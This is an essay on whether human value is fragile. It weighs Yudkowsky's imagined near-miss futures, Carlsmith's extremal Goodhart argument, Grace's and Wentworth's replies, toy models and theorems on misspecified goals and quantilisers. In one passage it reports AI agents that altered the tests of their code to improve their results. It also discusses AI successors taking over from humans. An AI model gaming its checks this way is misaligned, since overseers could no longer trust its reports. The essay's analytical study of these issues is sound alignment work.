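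The result depends on how readily people recoil. If they recoiled from 60% of worthless futures and 40% of good ones, a recoil would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a calm reaction would be equally strong evidence that the future was good. If one judge recoiled and another stayed calm, the probability would then remain at 50%.

Disagreement is also equally strong evidence when judges sometimes copy each other. Copying can only produce agreement, so when two judges differ, at least one of them was not copying. The readers who defended the world in *Failed Utopia #4-2* are therefore more informative than the same number who agreed that it was a failed utopia, unless Yudkowsky was right that the defenders were arguing for the sake of it.

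Some biases affect nearly everyone. If *Eutopia is Scary* is right that a good future would frighten people today, a thousand judges would all recoil from it, and their agreement would be little better evidence than one person's reaction.

Judges whose biases differ are more useful. Someone who was happy with a future with separate planets and tailor-made partners doesn't recoil from everything strange. If that person recoils from a mind that replays one experience forever, the reaction is better evidence than the same reaction from someone who dislikes every future that differs from the present. Researchers could show people several futures, including some alien but pleasant ones, and give more weight to the judges who don't reject them all.

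### One right answer or several

These calculations treat a reaction as a measurement of how good a future is. If there is one correct answer, and 30% of judges call a future worthless while 70% call it good, at least 30% of them are wrong. The more often judges disagree, the less anyone should trust a single reaction, including their own.

What people like and dislike about imagined futures may partly make up what they value, rather than only being evidence of it. If one person wants constant novelty and another is content with a few beloved routines, they can disagree about a future without either being mistaken, and a future that is nearly perfect for one may fall far short for the other. Disagreement then shows that people have different values, so anyone who says that value is fragile has to say whose values they mean.

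Philosophers are also divided on this. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26.1% favoured anti-realism. On the meaning of life, 32.1% called it objective, 33.0% subjective and 16.1% nonexistent. The two roles for reactions don't match these positions exactly. A moral realist can believe that it is objectively good for people to get what they themselves value. If so, different people's reactions still point to different targets.

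If reactions help to make up a person's values, it matters which reactions count. A first reaction may come from a misunderstanding, such as imagining one's own boredom, and people don't usually want a misunderstanding to decide what they value. What they would think after learning more and hearing the other side has a better claim to count. One reader of *Failed Utopia #4-2* at first disliked its world, then found it strangely appealing on further thought, but added that they hadn't thought about it long enough to know whether this would last. A survey that recorded only their first answer would have missed this change.

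Not every later reaction is a considered one, though. The AI in the story predicts that people will be considerably happier within about a week, and it is probably right. One reader observed that these people would be living in surroundings that a superhuman intelligence had designed to change what they care about. Their approval would result from that design. A change of mind after a good argument seems different, but arguments change people too, so it is hard to state a rule that separates the two cases. Another commenter on the same forum remarked that people don't have their values written inside their skulls in a programming language. Anyone trying to work out a person's values has to decide, for instance, what to do when the person says different things at different times.

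Both accounts may be partly true. Whether a universe contains any conscious minds seems to be a matter of fact, so someone who imagines a witness where there is none is mistaken. But it seems people can disagree about how much novelty is enough without anyone being wrong.

### Human differences as near misses

If small differences in values can ruin a future, the differences between humans' values might too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), which responds to Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the future.

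The argument starts from a reason to expect fragility that doesn't require imagining any particular future. Suppose an agent's values are similar enough to yours that you agree about nearly every choice in ordinary life. If the agent is very powerful, it will search a vastly larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest by its own values. Over that range, its values and yours may no longer correlate, so the option it likes best could be no better for you than one picked at random. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and says its supporters would need to explain much more about when and why the two sets of values stop correlating.

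The argument can apply to people as well as machines. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. From Balboa Park to West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all stop at the same stations. After that, one ends at Richmond and another at Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly every moral theory, but people with the power to build a universe would build wildly different ones depending on which theory they followed.

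Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith notes that the two groups have much in common, including their thinking styles and the blogs they write for. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of the most valuable kind of pleasure, and each faction might regard the others' universes as a waste.

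The argument also applies to Yudkowsky's examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse repeating the best experience over and over, or living in experience machines. He also knows a few people who are less convinced than Yudkowsky that moral importance depends on consciousness, though he calls this a fringe view. So for each of the three features Yudkowsky treats as critical, some people would give it less weight than he does. If a future without these features is worthless, then a future run by those friends could be worthless too, and they are, in effect, paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

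Carlsmith then extends the reasoning to a conclusion that he rejects and says Yudkowsky rejects too. If nobody else's values are exactly yours, only you can be trusted with the future. But your values may also shift a little when you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion, so perhaps only you at this very moment can be trusted. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He argues that anyone who accepts a general version of the fragility thesis needs some reason to stop before reaching the more extreme conclusion.

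Yudkowsky claims that only a few values are critical. Most people differ over politics, religion and food, and on his view those differences needn't ruin anything as long as everyone involved keeps sympathy, boredom and consciousness. If he is right, the argument doesn't apply to most human disagreements, but it still applies to his disagreement with Carlsmith's friends, which is about exactly the values he considers critical.

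Yudkowsky could instead say that those friends would change their minds if they understood the matter better. In his earlier writing on ethics, he advised against treating other humans as people with whom we have "nothing to argue about". He suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral framework with everyone else if, fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that cured them. Carlsmith replies that it would be very convenient if nearly all humans converged after reflection, but that nobody has yet defended this claim. Some commenters on Carlsmith's essay think the claim is false. One who returned to the essay two years later still found its plain statement of the argument helpful, and another answered that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about convergence.

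Disagreement about imagined futures is a problem for anyone who supports fragility by pointing to how many people recoil from them. If human values are alike, someone who happily accepts endless replay is either mistaken or evidence that the replay has some value, and supporters of the thesis have to explain why that person is mistaken. If human values differ deeply, people's recoil shows only that the future would be bad by their own standards, and isn't evidence about anyone else's values.

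### Whether people need to share values exactly

Several commenters on Carlsmith's essay argued that people can want different things without ruining one another's futures. One imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Each person's values are as useless to the others as a paperclip maximiser's, but they can all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. A future can be good enough for you if it includes what you value, even if your values don't determine the rest of it. This works for food, which people can divide, but less well for someone who wants the whole universe to be free of suffering, because a share can't satisfy that person.

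Another commenter pointed out that many people want, in part, for others to get what *they* want. A mother who wants her son to be happy in his own way doesn't need to know in advance what that will involve. If such a person gained enormous power, their values would stay aligned with those of the people they cared about, because their values refer to what those people want. The commenter admitted that this concern for others might not survive unlimited power and endless self-examination, but thought it plausible that it would in the right person. The AI in *Failed Utopia #4-2* can predict every objection Stephen will make, but it was not programmed to have this concern.

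A third reply was that people's theories differ more than their behaviour. People who argue fiercely about whether it is acceptable to endanger one life to save ten might act much more alike if they were leaders who regularly had to make that choice. On this view, a utilitarian who gained the power to fill the universe with bliss would look at the result, dislike it and revise the theory. This is reassuring only if first reactions are good guides to strange futures, which is the question at issue.

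Some commenters were gloomier than Carlsmith. One said that a future shaped by the average human's values would be worth as much to them as paperclips, and cited a newspaper story about a young British lottery winner who had spent his millions on drugs and orgies. Someone else found that he had also given a million pounds each to his mother, aunt and sister, and £1.4 million to his former wife, who had a new baby. These details made him sound generous, after the newspaper's summary had made him sound like someone with nothing worth preserving. A judgement about what a stranger would do with a galaxy, based on a paragraph about that stranger, is likely to change at least as easily with more information.

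People disagree in similar ways about AI successors, meaning AIs that have their own values and take over from humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a point about the present that resembles Hanson's about our distant descendants. The commenter argued that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were always bad for us, population growth would be bad for us, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The commenter was equally unworried by a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, provided the AIs were integrated into our culture and not especially warlike.

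One commenter replied that most humans care about one another at least a little, and rely on others not to cheat or kill them even when they could get away with it. The commenter estimated that about 1% of people lack this concern, and argued that since they already do a lot of damage, a population in which 90% lacked it would be a catastrophe. The two disagreed more about whether AIs would be like neighbours or like sociopaths than about how much difference in values is tolerable. Imagining a future full of AIs can't settle that, because each reader decides what the AIs are like while imagining it.

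Carlsmith suspects that much of the horror comes from imagining that a single agent wins control of everything and pushes its own values to the limit. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has that much power. He doesn't think sharing power would be enough to make the future good. A universe divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want drawing pins might still contain nothing good, and the humans might still be dead. But someone who would hate to see a neighbour's values fill every galaxy may be content to live beside that neighbour.

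## Whether a few imagined futures can stand for all near misses

Even if every judge agreed about Yudkowsky's three futures, in which a mind lacks boredom, contact with reality or consciousness, they would have agreed about only three of the countless ways to get human values slightly wrong. Yudkowsky says that some losses would not ruin the future, but Carlsmith points out that he sometimes seems to generalise to small changes in many directions, as when he writes that mutating his 1,000-byte specification of happiness would make the value fall off rapidly. Even if all three futures are worthless, they don't show that small changes in many other directions would also destroy most of the value.

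### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that each of Yudkowsky's cases removes a whole value. The cases show that value can't survive losing one of its components entirely, which she considers an odd meaning of "fragile". They provide little evidence about smaller errors, which value may survive.

Grace observes that human faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. Yet computer programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight unselected faces from a website that generates them, and all of them look normal, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009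 writing values down seemed closer to the plan for AI. Developers now train AI systems on huge numbers of examples, so she expects other kinds of errors, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy, and she asks why those would be a disaster.

Image generators have improved since 2022, so the evidence that machines can learn what ordinary faces look like is stronger now. But a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. A commenter on an earlier post by Grace suggested a better test, which is to find the image that a trained network rates as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat. In similar experiments, researchers who search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network tend to get noise and meaningless patterns, and they have to restrict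 the search to get recognisable pictures.

A network can therefore recognise cats reliably even if the image it scores highest as a cat is bizarre. Something similar happens with AI agents that pursue a score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions recent reports of agents that altered the tests of their code to improve their results. The faces support Grace's claim that learned values needn't leave out boredom, but they don't show what a powerful agent would do with values that are slightly off.

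### What counts as a small error

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to Grace's earlier post that nobody has said how to measure the distance between two sets of values. On a digital clock, 6:59 and 7:00 differ in every digit but are only a minute apart, while 1:00 and 7:00 differ in one digit and are six hours apart. Similarly, two descriptions of what is good might seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, or the other way round. Wentworth thinks value may not be very fragile when people measure distance with their own concepts, but is certainly fragile on many mathematically simple measures.

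Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, answered that machine learning seems good at learning which things are alike, since learned rules for recognising images or speech work well while hand-written ones break easily. Wentworth replied that a network can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do. He accepted that networks trained on richer data would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree, but he didn't expect the same for human values, and he thought nobody would be able to check whether it had happened.

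Shah and Wentworth were partly answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee, like an engineer who needs more than the survival of most earlier bridges before building the world's largest one. A person could agree with both by thinking that small errors will probably be harmless, but that nobody should rely on that prediction when the future is at stake.

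Wentworth's reply defends the warning about near misses, but it makes the imagined futures less useful as a sample of near misses. The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines sounds close to us because a short English phrase describes what it lacks. If an AI's errors are small by some other measure, they may lead to futures that no author has thought of, which could be better or worse than Yudkowsky's.

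Alex Turner, who reviewed the whole exchange, thought both sides were debating an incomplete claim. He defines fragility as how much the outcome changes when something disturbs the values of those in control, so it depends on the disturbance and on the process that turns values into outcomes. The disturbance might be a change to the goal an agent relentlessly maximises, or to the data from which an agent learns. Turner would also separate the question of which kinds of process withstand a given error from the question of which kinds people will actually build.

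Yudkowsky's three futures all assume much the same process, in which a single mind controls everything within reach and nobody ever corrects it. Grace's earlier post imagines a slower process, in which AI systems gradually take over more of the world's work while people keep modifying and replacing them. The result then depends on whether the corrections keep up with the systems' growing influence. Steve Byrnes, another participant, suggested that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. In either case, the same flaw in the AI's values could do much less harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result mathematically. It gives conditions under which endlessly pursuing a goal that omits some of what a person cares about makes things arbitrarily bad for that person, and shows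 that letting the person update the goal over time can improve the outcome.

Wentworth preferred to leave the process out, so that people who expect very different futures could use the same answer about fragility. He and Turner eventually agreed to ask whether, among the worlds that can come about, the one that ranks highest by the slightly wrong values is also nearly the best by the right ones.

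### A toy model

Wentworth illustrated this question with a toy model that, he warned, has a very long list of problems. It starts from the best possible world and moves a short distance away from it. If value changes smoothly, then close to the peak:

*loss of value = ½ × curvature × displacement²*

Curvature here means how sharply value falls in the direction of the move. Suppose the best world has a value of 1 and the displacement is 0.4. In a direction with a curvature of 0.1, the loss is ½ × 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.008, which hardly anyone would notice. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the loss from the same displacement is 0.8, which leaves a world with a value of 0.2.

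Suppose, with invented figures, that the world can vary in 100 directions, of which 3 have a curvature of 10 and 97 have a curvature of 0.1. A displacement of 0.4 in a direction picked at random reduces value by 0.032 on average, leaving about 97% of it. But an author who wants to show that near misses can be terrible will look for shocking cases, and those are in the 3 steep directions, where the same displacement destroys 80% of the value. Readers who see three such cases may conclude that near misses usually destroy 80% of the value, even if they judge each case perfectly.

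Three well-chosen examples can show that some directions are steep, but not what share of all directions are. This limit isn't a criticism of Yudkowsky's narrower claim that more than one value is critical.

The model measures how far the world moves, but the fragility thesis is about errors in values, and considering those instead can reverse the result. An agent might have exactly human values except for a slight extra liking for something, which pulls it away from the best world with a strength of 0.4. The agent moves the world until its other values balance the pull, at a displacement equal to the pull divided by the curvature. In the steep direction, the world moves only 0.04 and loses 0.008 in value. In the shallow direction, it moves 4 and loses 0.8, although the formula is unreliable that far from the peak. The steep direction is now the safe one because the agent cares about it as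 strongly as humans do.

This protection disappears as the agent's concern weakens. The table below shows this for the steep direction, keeping the pull at 0.4 and varying how much the agent cares about that direction compared with humans.

| Agent's concern compared with a human's | How far the world moves | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.80 |
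| 10% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| None | As far as it can | Depends on what is possible |

In this model, Grace is right that deleting a value is a special kind of error. An agent with half the human concern for novelty does nearly as well as one with all of it, but nothing restrains an agent with none. The table also shows that weakening a value without deleting it can do great damage, since a tenth of the usual concern leaves only a fifth of the value.

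### When a small error can cost everything

Turner mentions a mathematical result more general than the toy model. If an agent misjudges every possible world by at most some amount, the world it chooses can be worse than the best one by at most twice that amount. For example, if the largest error is 0.05, the agent may rate its favourite 0.05 too high and the best world 0.05 too low, so it could choose a world up to 0.1 worse. Nobody has to imagine a future to accept this result, and it seems to make near misses fairly safe.

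Training can check an AI's judgement only on a sample of situations, not on every one. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider what could go wrong if researchers knew that an AI's valuations were nearly right almost everywhere. They prove that, if worlds vary continuously, there is always some set of values that meets this standard and leads to the worst possible outcome once the AI becomes powerful enough. They construct it by taking the right values and adding a spike that gives the worst world the highest score. The spike can be thin enough for almost any test to miss it.

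Their railway example shows the problem on a small scale. An AI controls two switches, which have four possible combined settings. It rates three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. The AI therefore rates 75% of the settings correctly but always chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single wrong rating could still make the AI choose a crash.

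In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the research, Cross grants that limiting the largest error anywhere would rule out the most severe outcomes. But Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a tiny local change in the AI's values can drastically change the largest error. However, the theorem shows only that disastrous values exist. Cross and colleagues call the spike in these values unnatural, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. They don't estimate how often training would produce disastrous values, and without that estimate we can't say whether near misses are usually harmless.

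A limit on the largest error can also be less reassuring than it sounds. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that slightly values something people want only as a means to something else. Suppose reaching the real goal is worth 100, but 1,000 empty days follow each visit, so an agent that keeps returning averages about 0.1 a day. The designer mistakenly gives a stepping stone to the goal a reward of 5 a day. The agent stays on the stepping stone forever and achieves nothing that people want. The error is only a twentieth of what the goal is worth, and it adds something rather than deleting anything. But it is 50 times the daily average the agent could have achieved, so a guarantee of losing no more than twice the error is useless. This example counts against any general claim that small errors do little harm, and it supports Wentworth's point that "small" means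 little until someone says what to compare the error with.

### How strong optimisation finds the mistakes

Extremal Goodhart, the argument that Carlsmith applies to differences between humans, gives a reason to expect a powerful agent to find such errors. Suppose an agent scores nearly every world at its true value, which is between 0 and 1, but gives one world in 10,000 a random score between 2 and 3, however good or bad that world is. If the agent considers ten worlds, it has about a 0.1% chance of meeting a misrated one and will almost certainly choose well. If it considers 100,000, it will probably meet about ten misrated worlds, all of which score higher than any world it has rated correctly. It will therefore choose a misrated world, even though its values haven't changed and it has only searched more worlds.

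Because the random scores are unrelated to true value, the chosen world is on average no better than one picked at random. This result doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to a described future.

But the argument assumes that a random world is worthless. Carlsmith notes that the conclusion follows only for someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects a random arrangement of matter and energy to be boring. Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematical version, that the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing. Hardly anyone would dispute that most random arrangements of matter are worth close to nothing, since they would presumably be something like dust or gas. This judgement is much less controversial than the one about endless bliss.

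However, a near-miss agent may not be choosing at random among all arrangements of matter. If it still insists on conscious, happy beings but has a strange idea of what they should do all day, it is choosing among worlds full of happy beings, and a random one of those might be quite good. To conclude that its favourite world is worthless, one has to show either that it would choose a world without happy beings or that all the worlds with them are worthless too. Showing the second means relying again on intuitions about imagined futures.

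Cross and colleagues examine an agent that values everything people care about and wants more of each good, but trades the goods off at the wrong rate. Suppose people value a unit of A twice as much as a unit of B, while the agent values a unit of B twice as much as a unit of A. If the possible combinations form a quarter circle, the agent's choice is worth 80% of the best one by human standards. If they form a straight line, so that each unit of B costs a unit of A, the agent takes only B, and its choice is worth 50% of the best one.

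More extreme exchange rates can do more damage. In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that the worst outcome such an agent can produce is the least valuable world on the frontier, the set of worlds where nobody can have more of one good without less of another. Whether that world is a disaster depends on a human judgement that the theorem takes as given. People might judge a restaurant that serves a vast number of joyless meals to be worth half as much as a good one, or nothing.

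Marklund and colleagues show that, under their conditions, virtually any fixed goal about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information. The designers would have to identify a good outcome and a huge number of backups, because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that manages software, one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

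Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that an agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is a large assumption, because machines can learn from some cases and get new ones right, as with Grace's faces. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to cases where an agent can generalise within groups of outcomes but not between them. They argue that the list of backups would probably still be very long. The theorem doesn't settle how far an AI can generalise about values, which is close to what Wentworth and Shah disagreed about.

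They also find that limiting an agent's power to optimise can make a flawed goal useful, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The same thing happens in the example of the 100,000 worlds. A quantiliser is a proposed design that picks at random from its highest-rated options instead of taking the top one. If it picks from the top 1%, it has 1,000 worlds to choose from, only about ten of which are misrated, so it has about a 99% chance of getting a world that is among the best 1%. An agent that always takes the top-rated world gets a misrated one, which has only about a 1% chance of being among the best 1%, even though both agents have the same values and have searched the same worlds. This illustrates Turner's point that whether value is fragile depends on the process used to choose an outcome.

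### Whether a mind without boredom would still seek novelty

One of the three imagined futures may also be wrong about what the agent would do. A mind that doesn't value novelty for its own sake might still seek it as a means to other things. Yudkowsky answers that it would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option it had found. He is right in the standard mathematical version of this problem, where the options never change. The exploration that a good strategy needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of times the agent chooses, so an agent that makes a trillion choices explores about twice as much as one that makes a million.

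If the surroundings keep changing, however, an agent has to keep learning. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* compared animals that seem to get bored, such as parrots, dogs and humans, with animals that apparently don't, such as spiders, sea urchins and most fish. The first group tends to have larger brains, longer lives and fewer offspring, and to live in more varied conditions. The commenter inferred that as long as intelligent minds compete, they will keep changing one another's environment and will need something like boredom to stay in power. The evidence is thin, since the commenter mostly identified animals without boredom by how little they move. But the argument shows that Yudkowsky's answer relies on a single mind with no remaining rivals.

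Another commenter thought that even a paperclip maximiser would do plenty of interesting things, such as solving mathematical problems, developing advanced technology, studying the history that produced it and preparing to meet aliens. The commenter predicted that one could write more interesting books about its life than all the books so far written on Earth, and that its future would probably contain more human value than history has so far, though much less than a future shaped by human values. The same reasoning applies to the deluded mind. Any agent needs accurate beliefs to achieve its goals, so a mind that lives on false feelings would still have to understand the machinery that produces them.

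Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see all this, and that there would definitely be nobody to appreciate it. The commenter suggested that a machine that tracks its own progress towards a goal might have something like happiness. Yudkowsky thought this was a factual mistake about how minds work, not a difference in values. Another participant complained that he had never published the account of consciousness he was relying on.

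His reply is plausible for a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't work for the mind without boredom, which has nearly all human values and enjoys its experiences. If that mind has to keep making discoveries to protect its favourite moment, it might well enjoy them too. These discoveries could take up a tiny share of its universe and still outnumber all those humans have made. A reader who pictures one moment repeating everywhere will leave them out, and so underrate that universe unless the discoveries are worth nothing.
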